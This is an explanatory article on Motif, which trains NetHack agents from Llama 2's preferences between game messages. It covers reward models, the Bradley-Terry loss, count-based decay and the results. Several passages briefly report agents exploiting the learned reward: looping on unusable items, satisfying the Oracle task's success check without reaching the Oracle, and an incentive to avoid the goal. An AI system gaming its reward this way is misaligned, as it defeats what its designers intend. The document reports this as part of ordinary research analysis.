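# Learning reward models from language-model preferences over observations

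## Reinforcement learning, rewards and preferences

Reinforcement learning from language-model preferences trains an agent (a program that acts in an environment, such as a game or a robot simulation) when the task gives it too little feedback to learn from. A language model reads short descriptions of two moments in the environment and picks the better one. A small neural network, the reward model, learns from many such choices to score any single moment. The agent then learns by trial and error to reach moments with high scores. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) introduced the version that later systems extend or modify, and tested it on the dungeon game NetHack.

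### An agent, a key and a door

An agent in a small maze of rooms might have the task of opening a locked door whose key is in another room. At each time step the agent receives an observation, which might be a picture of the room around it, a list of what it carries and a line of text. It then chooses an action, such as a step north or "pick up", and the environment changes and returns a reward, a single number. The agent's policy, usually a neural network, is the rule it uses to choose actions from what it observes. An observation normally shows only part of the environment's state (from the first room the agent can't see a key in the third), so a good policy often has to use earlier observations as well as the latest one.

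The agent's aim is a high discounted return, the sum of all its rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots = \sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t$$

The discount factor γ is a number a little below 1. Suppose γ is 0.99, opening the door gives a reward of 1, and nothing else gives any reward. Opening the door at step 50 gives a return of about 0.61, and opening it at step 300 gives about 0.05, so the agent gets a higher return by opening it sooner. Since both the policy and the environment can be random, the training algorithm tries to increase the expected return. Roughly, it runs the agent for many episodes, then makes the actions that came before better-than-expected returns more likely.

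An untrained policy acts more or less at random. If the shortest solution takes 20 moves and the agent picks among four actions, its chance of hitting that sequence is one in 4²⁰, or about one in a trillion. Longer solutions also exist, so the real odds of success are better, but they worsen as the maze grows and as more things have to happen in the right order. Until the agent succeeds once, every episode returns zero, so every policy it has tried scores the same and the algorithm has no information about how to improve. Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024) write in *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* that a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise is easy to define and describes the goal accurately, but provides "zero gradients almost everywhere". Researchers call such a reward sparse.

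Even after the agent first succeeds, it still has to work out which of its actions led to the reward. It picked up the key and bumped into the wall many steps before the same reward, but only picking up the key helped. This is the credit assignment problem, and it gets harder as the gap between the useful action and the reward grows.

An obvious repair is to pay the agent something for picking up the key. The reward that the task defines is the extrinsic reward, and any reward that a designer adds to guide the agent is an intrinsic reward. Zheng and colleagues write the combination as

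$$\bar r(o) = r(o) + \beta \, r^{\text{int}}(o)$$

where *o* is the observation and β sets the weight of the added term. Writing the intrinsic reward by hand works for keys and doors. It also requires somebody who already knows how to solve the task, and that person has to start again for the next one.

### Paying for novelty

Much research has therefore looked for an intrinsic reward that needs no knowledge of the task, usually one based on novelty. In an environment with few states, the designer can count the visits *n*(*s*) to each state *s* and give the agent a reward of 1/*n*(*s*) or 1/√*n*(*s*). The reward shrinks with each visit, so the agent seeks out states it has visited less often. Eventually it picks up the key, because holding the key is itself a new state.

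Counting visits to states fails once most states occur only once. An alternative is to train a network to predict something about the agent's experience and reward the agent for the network's errors, which tend to be larger in unfamiliar places. But an agent rewarded for failing to predict the next image will keep watching a television showing static, because static never becomes predictable. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) avoided this by training one network to predict the output of a second network with fixed random weights. That output is a deterministic function of the current observation, so the error shrinks wherever the agent has spent time. They tested the bonus on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game of keys, doors and deadly obstacles where rewards lie hundreds of steps apart even under optimal play. An agent trained with only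 the bonus consistently found more than half of the rooms on the first level, and their best agent, trained with both the bonus and the game's own reward, often found 22 of the 24.

Rewarding novelty can work on Montezuma's Revenge, a famously hard game, but the 24 rooms of its first level are the same every time. In environments that change from episode to episode, many methods use an episodic count, which tracks how often an observation has appeared in the current episode only. *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses* (Henaff, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) showed that this count easily fails. In MiniHack, a suite of small tasks made from NetHack's parts, the observation includes a time counter, so every observation is unique and every count is 1. NovelD, a leading novelty method, failed completely on the paper's two example tasks for this reason. Counting the agent's position instead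 fixed only the first task, and counting the game's text messages fixed only the second. The paper's own method, E3B, measures novelty in a learned representation that tends to keep what the agent's actions can affect, and it set a new best result across 16 MiniHack tasks. Klissarov and colleagues later tried E3B on the sparse-reward tasks of full NetHack and found no benefit over random network distillation.

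*The NetHack Learning Environment* (Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues, 2020) made the game NetHack into a testbed for learning agents. It reports that agents rewarded only with the random-network bonus made no significant progress through the dungeon, even when the dungeon was the same in every episode. Adding the bonus to an extrinsic reward helped in some cases. On the task of finding the first staircase down, it raised the monk character's success rate from 77% to 91% but lowered the wizard's from 80% to 67%.

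Most new things are useless, and a better measure of novelty would not solve that problem. *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (Du, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a household robot that tries every possible arrangement of the furniture, each of them new but worthless. People explore using what they already know, so they try the key on the door and are wary of the snake. Du and colleagues cite earlier work in which human players explored far worse once a game's objects lost their familiar meaning. A novelty bonus lacks this kind of prior knowledge about which discoveries are promising.

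### Rewards from comparisons

People have this knowledge but find it hard to write down as a formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used comparisons instead. Contractors watched two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and said which was better, that the two were equally good, or that they could not compare them. A network learned to predict these answers, and the agent trained with the network's output as its reward while contractors compared new clips of its behaviour. Each answer took three to five seconds on average, and the experiments used between 30 minutes and five hours of human time, covering less than 1% of what the agent did. With about an hour of feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, a task for which nobody had a reward function.

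To get from answers to numbers, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from pairwise preferences. For two single observations *a* and *b* with scores *r*(*a*) and *r*(*b*), it gives the probability that the judge prefers *a* as

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}}$$

When two options have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring option's chance to about 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to about 95%. Chess ratings work the same way: the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. Training adjusts the network to make the judge's actual answers as probable as possible.

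The formula makes strong assumptions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says that each item has one underlying strength, that observed preferences are a noisy reflection of those strengths, and that only the difference between two scores matters. These assumptions don't fit a judge who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, because no three numbers can be in that order. They also don't fit a judge whose opinion of A depends on what it is compared with. The formula also implies that mistakes become vanishingly rare as the gap between scores widens, but tired contractors still make mistakes when the gap is wide. Christiano and colleagues corrected for this by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which keeps the predicted probability from going above 95%.

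Predicted preferences depend only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change them. But it can change what an agent learns to do, because an agent that collects the reward at every step then earns 5 extra points for each step the episode lasts. The zero point therefore has to be set separately. Christiano and colleagues shifted the rewards to have an average of zero.

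Sun and Shen (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model needs only to rank items correctly, so an ordinary binary classifier can replace the Bradley–Terry objective. They study language-model training, where the reward model typically scores one finished answer. An agent that adds up rewards over thousands of steps needs more than a ranking. For example, an agent choosing between one event worth 3 and two events worth 2 each should choose the two events, which total 4. Squaring the scores keeps the ranking the same, but the agent should then choose the single event, because it is worth 9 and the other two total 8.

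### From human judges to a language model

Human labelling is the expensive part of learning a reward model from preferences. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced some of the human labellers with a language model while training a chat assistant to be harmless. The assistant wrote two responses to a provocative prompt, and a language model then answered a multiple-choice question about which response better fitted a written principle. These answers were used to train a preference model, which supplied the reward. People still provided the labels for helpfulness, but for harmlessness they supplied only around ten principles instead of the usual tens of thousands of labels. Bai and colleagues called this "RL from AI Feedback". They had first tested language models as judges on 438 comparisons of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and the trend suggested that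 models of more than 52 billion parameters would rival preference models trained on human labels. They also warned that the technique automates decisions further and may well obscure them.

Klissarov and colleagues applied the idea to an agent in a game, with a language model as the annotator. The language model compares the captions of two observations (short texts that describe an event in each) and labels the first, the second or neither as preferred. A reward model then learns from these labels using the Bradley–Terry formula, with an extra term for "neither". In experiments with human annotators, Christiano and colleagues found comparisons of clips significantly more helpful than comparisons of single states, but a caption normally describes a single moment.

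Why ask for comparisons, when one could simply ask the language model what to do next? Klissarov and colleagues appeal to the principle that it is often easier to evaluate than to generate. To choose moves, the model would need a description in words of everything on the screen and a grasp of every available action. To say that "The door opens." is a better sign than bumping into a wall, it needs neither. Cost points the same way. An agent may need billions of steps of practice, and Zheng and colleagues note that querying a large model at every one of them is out of reach for many applications. A small reward model, once trained, can score every step cheaply. (Other systems take different things from the language model, such as a score for each observation, program code that computes the reward, or a suggested goal to match against the caption.)

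The principle that judging is easier than generating also has support outside games. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves that, for one common type of reward model, learning to tell right answers from wrong ones need not make the underlying language model much better at producing right ones. In the accompanying experiment, a small model learned to recognise Hamiltonian cycles (routes through a network that visit every point exactly once) without learning to generate them. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) calls the advantage of verification over generation a recurring finding in a large literature, but notes that writing out in full what would count as acceptable is generation, unlike judging a supplied object. Comparing two given captions is judging, the easier task. Still, anyone can check whether a Hamiltonian cycle is correct, whereas whether finding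 a key is better than killing a rat depends on the rest of the game. The annotator's answer is therefore partly a forecast, and theorems about verification don't guarantee that the forecast is any good.

### NetHack and its tasks

In NetHack the player guides a hero down through more than 50 dungeon levels to fetch the Amulet of Yendor, then back up and out to offer it to a god. The game generates new levels each time, so players rarely meet the same situation twice and can't rely on memorising a route. It also hides whatever the hero can't see. Küttler and colleagues put successful expert games at tens of thousands of turns and average successful ones at hundreds of thousands. *Dungeons and Data* (2022), which presents a large collection of recorded games, reports that episodes are 10 to 100 times as long as those in the strategy game StarCraft II. For agents that start with no prior knowledge,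 *BALROG* (2024), a benchmark of language models on games, lists sparse reward, credit assignment, length and randomness as the main obstacles.

The NetHack Learning Environment lets programs play NetHack with its rules unchanged. Each observation contains a 21-by-79 grid of symbols showing the visible map, a list of statistics such as health, hunger and depth, the hero's inventory, and the game's current text message. The agent can choose from 93 actions, including walking, kicking and praying. The environment runs at about 14,000 steps per second on a laptop, which makes a billion steps of training practical.

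NetHack's messages make the game convenient for a language model because they serve as ready-made captions. According to Klissarov and colleagues, a message appears on about 10% to 20% of screens and typically describes an event, such as the hero killing a monster, beginning to starve or walking into a wall. NetHack also has an extensive wiki and decades of written advice, the kind of text that language models learn from on the internet. The messages and the written advice both favour the method, so an environment without them is a harder test.

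Klissarov and colleagues used five tasks from the environment, some with modified rewards. In the score task, the agent's reward is the increase in the in-game score, which early on comes mostly from killing monsters and going deeper. This reward is fairly dense, but it is only a proxy, since experts can win the game while deliberately keeping their score low. Küttler and colleagues' basic agent averaged 748 points as a monk and 11 as a tourist, while human players who win score from the low hundreds of thousands to tens of millions.

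The other four tasks have sparse rewards. Three of them give 50 points only when the agent first enters dungeon level 2, 3 or 4. The agent may have to kick in locked doors or search bare walls for hidden passages to descend even one level. The last task gives 50 points for reaching the Oracle, a character whom the game places at random between levels 5 and 9, so the agent must survive several descents and often search each level thoroughly. Küttler and colleagues trained agents on an earlier version of this task, with a reward of 1,000, both with and without the random-network bonus. Only one agent, a valkyrie, found the Oracle, in a single lucky episode.

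## How Motif turns comparisons of game messages into a reward

Motif gives an agent intermediate rewards on tasks like finding the Oracle. Klissarov and colleagues work in three phases, finishing each before starting the next. First the annotator labels pairs of messages, then the reward model learns from the labels, and finally the agent trains on the reward model's rewards.

### Asking Llama 2 which message is better

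The first phase starts from about ten million observations, without actions or rewards, collected from earlier NetHack agents during their own training. Klissarov and colleagues drew 500,000 random pairs of these observations and showed the annotator only the message from each. They used the same pairs in all their main experiments, so changing the annotator's instructions required new labels but no new observations.

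The annotator was the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, a language model that Meta released in 2023. Klissarov and colleagues first asked it about NetHack, and its answer gave a good account of the dungeon, the Amulet of Yendor and the rule that a dead hero stays dead. FLAN-T5 XXL, another language model, wrongly described NetHack as a first-person shooter. Because Llama 2 answered well, they used it without further training on NetHack. Using a model this way would fail in an environment that no language model's training data covers, and they suggest fine-tuning the annotator for such cases.

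A standing instruction tells the model to act as an honest judge of good play and progress in NetHack. Klissarov and colleagues found that this wording helped the model stick to the two messages, whereas some other prompts led it to invent events that appeared in neither. The question itself has four parts. The model must:

1. state what it knows of NetHack, including the goal of the game;
2. analyse what each message means, using only the message and that knowledge;
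3. compare the two;
4. answer 1, 2 or None, according to which message more likely means progress towards the goal.

The order matters because a language model writes one word at a time, and each word depends on the text before it. If the model writes its analysis first, it can use that analysis when it answers. Researchers call this chain-of-thought prompting.

The default prompt also includes advice to favour agents that raise the game score, for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or taking the stairs down. Motif's usual reward therefore comes from this advice as well as the model's general knowledge. A designer can replace the advice or leave it out.

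Klissarov and colleagues print one of Llama 2's answers in full. The first message it compared was "There is a staircase up here. You see here an orcish helm." The second, which appears when the hero bumps into a wall, was "It's solid stone." The model restated the goal of the game, then wrote that the staircase suggested a way deeper into the dungeon and that the helmet could help in combat. It found no sign of a way down, a monster or treasure in the second message, and answered 1, meaning the first message.

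Klissarov and colleagues present this answer as a clear example of the model anticipating what an event could lead to. The label is reasonable because the helmet is a good enough reason to choose the first message. But half of the model's argument is wrong, since a "staircase up" in NetHack leads back towards the exit, not deeper. The reward model receives only the label, so the error in the reasoning doesn't affect it.

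In the paper's other printed example, the model compared a blank message with "It's solid stone." and output None. The label was again sensible, although the model again misread the message, this time as a description of the floor under the hero. Its response added that a description would be more helpful if it included the hero's surroundings, inventory and depth, which matter for judging progress. That is a fair criticism of the input, since a NetHack message leaves out nearly everything else on the screen.

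A short program searches each reply for an answer and accepts small variations in format. If it finds no answer, it continues the conversation by asking which description is best and listing the three permitted answers. If the second reply also lacks an answer, Klissarov and colleagues drop the pair. For most versions of the prompt, the model gave a usable answer about 90% of the time.

When the two messages are identical, the program records a tie without asking the language model. This happened in roughly 5% to 10% of pairs, often because both messages were blank. Since 80% to 90% of NetHack screens show no message, two screens drawn at random from ordinary play would both be blank at least 64% of the time. The pairs must therefore contain far more messages than ordinary play does, which is useful because comparing two blanks teaches the reward model almost nothing.

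### Fitting scores to the labels

The second phase trains the reward model, a network that takes an observation *o* and returns one number, *r*(*o*). Klissarov and colleagues train it to minimise this loss, in which the Bradley–Terry formula gives each probability *P* from the gap between two scores:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbb{1}[y=1]\log P(o_1 \succ o_2) + \mathbb{1}[y=2]\log P(o_2 \succ o_1) + \mathbb{1}[y=\varnothing]\log\sqrt{P(o_1 \succ o_2)\,P(o_2 \succ o_1)}\Big]$$

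Here *y* is the label, with ∅ standing for None, and 𝔼 is the average over all labelled pairs. The symbol 𝟙[…] equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, so each pair uses only one of the three terms. For a pair with a winner, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the winner. It is close to zero when that probability is high and grows as the probability falls.

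The logarithm of a square root is half the logarithm of the number under the root, so the last term equals ½ log P(o₁ ≻ o₂) + ½ log P(o₂ ≻ o₁), which is how Zheng and colleagues write it. A tie therefore counts as half a preference for each observation.

Suppose the network currently scores the first message 1.5 and the second −0.5. The gap is 2, so the predicted probability that the annotator prefers the first message is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 0.88. The loss then depends on the label:

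| Annotator's answer | Loss | Slope of the loss as the gap grows | Effect of a training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| First message | 0.13 | −0.12 | widens the gap a little |
| Second message | 2.13 | +0.88 | narrows the gap a lot |
| None | 1.13 | +0.38 | narrows the gap moderately |

The slope of the loss is the predicted probability minus the first message's share of the vote, which is 1, 0 or ½. For a tie, the loss is lowest when the two scores are equal. Its value there is 0.69, the negative natural logarithm of one half, so a loss of 0.69 on a tie doesn't mean the network has made a mistake.

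If the same two messages come up several times with different answers, the network learns to predict a probability that reflects the mix of answers. For example, if the annotator picks the first message six times, the second twice and None twice, the first message has seven votes out of ten, counting each tie as half. The loss is then lowest when the predicted probability that the first message is preferred is 0.7, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.85 between the two messages' rewards.

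The gap between two scores depends on how consistently the annotator chooses one message over the other, which isn't the same as how much better that message is. The annotator might always choose a few gold pieces over a blank message, and always choose a hidden door over a blank message too. From those labels alone, the network can't tell that the door is worth more. Klissarov and colleagues also set the language model to answer with very little randomness, so the same question would usually get the same answer. The spread of the scores then probably depends mostly on how many other messages each message beats. This gives a sensible ranking, but the sizes of the scores also matter because an agent adds up its rewards.

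"None" also covers both ties and pairs that Llama 2 can't compare. Christiano and colleagues counted an "equally good" answer as half a vote for each clip and left incomparable pairs out of the data. Klissarov and colleagues describe "None" mainly as a way for Llama 2 to decline when uncertain, which reduces the number of mistaken labels. But the loss treats every "None" as a tie. When Llama 2 answers "None" out of uncertainty, training pulls the two messages' scores together, even if one event is much better than the other.

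Motif's loss is also more sensitive to individual labeling mistakes. Christiano and colleagues allowed for random answers, so the loss from one label that contradicted the reward model could never rise much above 3. Motif's loss has no such allowance. If the two messages' scores differ by 5 and the annotator picks the lower-scoring one, the loss is about 5, and it grows as the gap widens. One bad label on a clear-cut pair can therefore have a large effect on training, though with hundreds of thousands of pairs most of these effects should average out if the mistakes are random.

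Klissarov and colleagues trained the network on 80% of the labelled pairs and used the other 20% to check its predictions. They stopped after ten passes through the data, around when the loss on the held-out pairs levelled off.

Motif's reward model could take the whole observation as input, but for simplicity Klissarov and colleagues gave it only the message. The network processes the text character by character, so it can give a reasonable score to a message that wasn't in its training data. For example, "You kill the gecko!" shares most of its letters with "You kill the newt!" But the score doesn't depend on the rest of the screen, so "You hit the gnome lord!" scores the same whether the hero is healthy or nearly dead. Adding the hero's health to the network's input wouldn't solve this by itself, because the annotator was given only messages and its labels carry no information about health.

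To see what the network had learned, Klissarov and colleagues ranked the messages in held-out data by score. "The door opens." and "You find a hidden door." were among the highest, along with messages about moving a boulder, descending the stairs and killing small monsters. Messages about an unknown command and a kick aimed at the hero's kitten were near the bottom, as was a prompt asking whether to attack a character called Sneem. The ranking mostly matches how a human player would rank the messages, apart from some bias towards longer ones.

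The high score for opening a door also makes credit assignment easier, because the agent receives a reward when the door opens and not only when it finds what is behind it.

### From a score to a reward

Klissarov and colleagues don't pass the raw scores to the agent. They process them in three steps, which for a message *m* come to:

$$z(m) = \frac{r(m) - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad r^{\text{int}}(m) = \mathbb{1}[z(m) \ge \epsilon]\;\frac{z(m)}{N(m)^3}$$

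Motif first normalises the scores. Zheng and colleagues specify that μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores over the annotated dataset, so the normalised score *z* measures how far a message is above or below average. Subtracting the mean also sets the zero point, which the Bradley–Terry loss does not determine.

The second step sets every normalised score below a threshold ε to zero. Klissarov and colleagues set ε at the median, so half of the scores in the dataset give the agent no reward. If the scores in the worked example were already normalised and the median were 0, the message at 1.5 would keep its score and the message at −0.5 would drop to zero.

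Motif makes this cut to reduce noise from an imperfect annotator, and acknowledges that the cut discards information. Kicking the kitten has one of the lowest scores, but after the cut it gives zero reward, the same as a message just below the median. The intrinsic reward can therefore encourage good actions but hardly ever penalises bad ones. If the median lies a little below the mean, a few messages between the two give slightly negative rewards. Rewards that are nearly all zero or positive also favour survival, since an agent that lives longer has more chances to collect them.

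The third step divides the reward by the cube of the episodic count *N*(*m*), the number of times the message has appeared in the current episode. A reward of 1.5 on a message's first appearance falls to 0.19 (1.5/8) on the second, 0.06 (1.5/27) on the third, and 0.0015 (1.5/1000) on the tenth.

Dividing by the cube of the count caps the total reward an agent can earn by repeating a message. "The door opens." is one of the highest-scoring messages, and an agent can open and close the same door any number of times. If the message is worth 1.5 and the agent opens the door 1,000 times, it would earn 1,500 without the division, ignoring the discount. Dividing by the count itself would reduce that to about 11, but the total would keep growing with more repetitions. Dividing by the cube gives 1.80, and the total can never exceed 1.81, because the sum 1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + … never exceeds about 1.202.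 After the first few openings, the agent does better to look for something else.

The same limit reduces the effect of a mistakenly high score for the blank message, which appears on most screens. The agent would collect almost all of that reward within the first few blank screens of an episode.

Motif counts messages by their exact text. Killing a newt and killing a gecko produce different messages, so each earns its full reward once, while killing a second newt earns an eighth as much as the first. Picking up two gold pieces and picking up three also count as different events. NetHack has many distinct messages, and Zheng and colleagues recorded around 70,000 in their own runs.

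### What happens without the count

Klissarov and colleagues tested different values of the threshold and the exponent on the score task. The agent performed well across a wide range of values for both, but it failed when they set the exponent to zero, which removes the count altogether.

They attribute the failure to a mismatch between the annotator's preferences and the agent's available actions. Llama 2 favours messages about armour, weapons and other objects, because picking up and using equipment is a standard way to make a hero stronger. But the score task doesn't include the actions needed to use these objects. The agent could keep producing the messages without ever getting the benefit, and it looped endlessly, trying to do something it couldn't.

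The annotator couldn't have prevented these loops, because it compares messages without knowing which actions the agent can take. The count soon reduces the reward for repeating a message that doesn't lead to progress, but the agent still gets the first few rewards for it.

They found a related problem with food. The environment has an "eat" action, but the agent couldn't use it on most of the items it carried. They changed the environment instead of the reward, so that one key makes the agent eat a random item from its inventory.

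The count matters a great deal, but Llama 2's preferences also contribute to Motif's performance. Klissarov and colleagues tested this by giving every message a score of 1 in place of the learned score, so the agent still had a reason to explore because it earned a reward for any new message, whatever its content. On the score task, neither this version nor the established novelty methods improved significantly on an agent trained with the extrinsic reward alone, while Motif clearly did. The constant-score version and the novelty methods also made no meaningful progress on the Oracle task.

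Zheng and colleagues found that a different reward also depended on the count. They rewarded the agent according to how similar the words of each message were to the words of a written goal. With the episodic count, this reward worked well on three sparse-reward tasks, but without the count the agent's success rate was zero on all three. An agent in NetHack seems unable to use message scores, whether from preferences or from word similarity, without some limit on repetition. The test with every score set to 1 shows that limiting repetition isn't enough without good scores.

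The reward model always gives the same message the same score, but dividing that score by the count makes the reward depend on what has already happened in the episode. The agent therefore needs some memory of earlier messages to predict the reward.

### Training the agent on a frozen reward

In the third phase the agent plays NetHack and learns from a weighted sum of the intrinsic and extrinsic rewards:

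$$r_{\text{effective}}(o) = \alpha_1\, r^{\text{int}}(o) + \alpha_2\, r(o)$$

The intrinsic weight α₁ is 0.1 throughout. The extrinsic weight α₂ is also 0.1 on the score task but 10 on the sparse-reward tasks, where success gives 50 points. Reaching the goal therefore adds 500 to the weighted sum, while the first appearance of a message with a normalised score of 1.5 adds 0.15. Until the agent first reaches the goal, however, the extrinsic part is zero, so the messages provide the only feedback.

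Klissarov and colleagues also varied the extrinsic weight on the score task. The agent did best when this weight was about equal to the weight on Motif's reward. As the extrinsic weight rose, performance tended to fall, until the agent scored no better than one trained without Motif's reward. Motif's reward therefore helps only if it is large enough, relative to the task's own reward, to influence what the agent does.

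In some experiments, Klissarov and colleagues set α₂ to zero, so the agent learned from the annotator's preferences alone. Their released code notes that, for those runs on the staircase tasks, they also changed the episode to end only when the hero died, and not when the hero reached the goal. Otherwise the agent would have had a reason to avoid the goal, because it would have received no new messages after reaching it.

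Motif trains the agent with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used method that limits how much the policy changes in a single update. In these experiments, the training objective gives no further benefit for raising a successful action's probability more than 10% above what it was when the agent collected the data. Smaller updates slow learning but make it less likely that one lucky episode ruins a working policy.

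The agent's network is a standard NetHack baseline called Chaotic Dwarven GPT-5, which is unrelated to OpenAI's model of that name. Separate parts of the network process the game's message, the hero's statistics and the area of the map around the hero. According to Zheng and colleagues, the combined result goes into a recurrent layer, which gives the agent a memory by carrying information from one step to the next. The agent therefore receives far more information than the annotator or the reward model. Neither of those has any information about the map or the controls, so the agent must learn for itself which movements and keystrokes produce "The door opens."

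Klissarov and colleagues ran 480 copies of the game in parallel on one GPU and 20 CPU cores, at about 20,000 steps per second. At that speed, a run of two billion steps, the default in the released code, would take a little over a day. The annotator makes at most 500,000 comparisons, or one for every 4,000 steps of such a run, and several agents can share one reward model.

The reward model is frozen before agent training begins. In the code that Klissarov and colleagues released, the three phases are separate commands, and the last one loads the finished reward model from disk. During agent training, the network's weights, the mean, the standard deviation and the threshold stay fixed. Only the episodic counts change, and they reset at the start of each episode. Llama 2 generates no new preferences from the agent's experience.

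Christiano and colleagues, by contrast, kept updating the reward model as people judged the agent's latest behaviour. They found that this improved performance and stopped the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. A reward that changes during training creates its own difficulties, so they chose training algorithms that could cope with it.

Motif's agent learns from a fixed reward, which is easier than learning from a changing one. But if the agent finds a message that the reward model scores higher than its meaning warrants, no later comparison will correct the score. This risk grows as the agent improves, because a better player reaches parts of the game and sees messages that were rare or absent in the recordings. The reward model can score those messages only by their resemblance to text it has already seen.

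Klissarov and colleagues say they freeze the reward for simplicity. Freezing it also makes it easy to reuse. Annotation takes up to several days of GPU time, according to Zheng and colleagues, but once it is done, the same reward model can train agents on the score, staircase and Oracle tasks without querying Llama 2 again.

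## How agents trained on Motif's reward played NetHack

Klissarov and colleagues used the reward model to train agents on all five tasks, some with Motif's reward alone and some with the extrinsic reward added. For comparison, they trained other agents on the extrinsic reward, either alone or with the random network distillation bonus. They also tried the NovelD and E3B bonuses on the score, level 4 and Oracle tasks. They tested six weights for each novelty bonus, so a badly chosen weight is unlikely to explain the bonuses' weak results.

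The main results average ten training runs for each kind of agent. The runs differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes all the random choices, but their results can still differ widely. Klissarov and colleagues plot most of the results as curves and print few values, so it is easier to tell which agents did better than by how much.

### Results on the five tasks

On the score task, agents trained on Motif's reward alone scored higher than agents trained on the score itself. Agents trained on both rewards did best. As far as Klissarov and colleagues know, no agent trained only on an intrinsic reward had previously beaten one trained on the environment's own reward in a complex task where that reward is fairly dense.

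An agent trained only on Motif's reward can score more than one trained on the score itself, because the training algorithm improves the current policy in small steps rather than searching for the best possible one. An agent trained on the score can therefore settle into habits that earn points quickly and never learn the ones that would earn more later. A reward that measures the score less accurately can produce a higher score if it is easier to learn from.

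Motif's reward also contained a lot of information about the score, because the default prompt advises Llama 2 to favour agents that raise it. Klissarov and colleagues repeated the experiment with a "zero-knowledge" prompt that omits this advice, so Llama 2 had to infer what counts as good play. Agents trained on the resulting reward alone still performed well, but agents scored significantly higher when the prompt included the advice.

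Llama 2 compared observations from agents trained on the score. Motif's agents do not seem to have merely copied those agents, because the reward model had no record of their actions and Motif's agents did significantly better, sometimes scoring twice as high.

NetHack's score doesn't always match progress towards winning, so *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026), a study of language agents in the game, uses a metric from the BALROG benchmark, based on human games, as its main measure of progress. Results also depend on the character played. Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments*, note that most earlier work, Motif included, used only the monk, one of NetHack's 13 characters. The monk is a relatively easy choice, since Küttler and colleagues' basic agent scored far higher with it than with the tourist.

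On the staircase tasks, Motif's reward helped more when the goal was deeper. When the goal was level 2, agents trained with Motif learned faster than those trained with the other methods, but agents trained with random network distillation ended with a higher success rate. When the goal was level 3 or 4, neither agents trained on the extrinsic reward alone nor those given the random network distillation bonus ever succeeded. Agents trained on Motif's reward alone made significant progress on both tasks, and adding the extrinsic reward improved their performance further.

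This is roughly what one would expect from a sparse reward. Küttler and colleagues' basic monk already found the first staircase in most episodes without any bonus, so an agent aiming for level 2 has plenty of successes to learn from. An agent aiming for level 4 may never succeed, in which case it can learn only from Motif's reward.

The results for level 4 are mixed. The main text of the Motif paper reports no benefit from NovelD or E3B over random network distillation, which had no success on that level. Its appendix reports that some additional baselines did gain on level 4 when combined with the extrinsic reward. The additional baselines include a version of Motif that gives every message a score of 1, which may account for some of the gain.

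On the Oracle task, agents trained on both Motif's reward and the extrinsic reward succeeded about 30% of the time, while agents trained on the extrinsic reward alone never succeeded. But the successful agents usually satisfied the environment's test for success without going near the real Oracle, so the 30% doesn't measure how well they explored the dungeon.

Zheng and colleagues reran Motif from its released code, with a newer language model as the annotator and five runs per agent. Motif again succeeded on the level 3, level 4 and Oracle tasks, while agents trained on the extrinsic reward alone failed on all three. The replication is useful, though two researchers worked on both papers. Zheng and colleagues also object that the comparison favours Motif, because its observations came from a billion earlier steps of training on the score. Even on the sparse-reward tasks, Motif therefore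 benefited indirectly from a dense reward that the other agents never received.

### What Llama 2's scores add

The version of Motif that gives every message a score of 1 leaves out only Llama 2's preferences among the messages. It brought no significant gain on the score task and no real progress on the Oracle task, so Motif's gains on those tasks must come from scoring some messages higher than others.

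Zheng and colleagues got suitable scores without a language model. Their much simpler reward, based on word similarity to a written goal, matched Motif or came close to it on the tasks they tried. The goal was the advice from Motif's default prompt about killing monsters, collecting gold and going down the stairs. Early in the game, a message that shares words with that advice is often good news, so judging it may not require much understanding. Word similarity failed when the goal included things to avoid, as in collecting gold without killing monsters.

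### Rewards for events that lead to progress

Klissarov and colleagues think Motif works well because Llama 2 often prefers events that are likely to lead to something good, even when the events themselves achieve little. They call the result an anticipatory reward. Opening a door, for example, earns no points, but there may be a staircase behind it.

They compare this reward to a value function, which gives the return an agent can expect from a given state onwards:

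$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right]$$

Here π is the agent's policy, and the bar means that the agent starts in state *s*. Suppose reaching a staircase gives a reward of 1, half of all doors lead to a staircase, and the walk from the door takes 50 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the value of standing at a newly opened door is 0.5 × 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.30.

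An agent rewarded only at the staircase has to learn that an action 50 steps earlier led to the reward, even though the same action leads nowhere half the time. If opening the door immediately gives a reward of about 0.30, the agent can learn to open doors from that reward. In effect, Llama 2 has already done part of the credit assignment, using what people have written about doors.

Motif rewards the agent for opening a door, before the agent sees the room behind it. A novelty bonus rewards the agent for seeing the new room, so the agent must learn by trial and error that doors tend to lead to new rooms. Klissarov and colleagues note that earlier researchers had seen people give rewards the way Motif does when they trained learning agents by hand.

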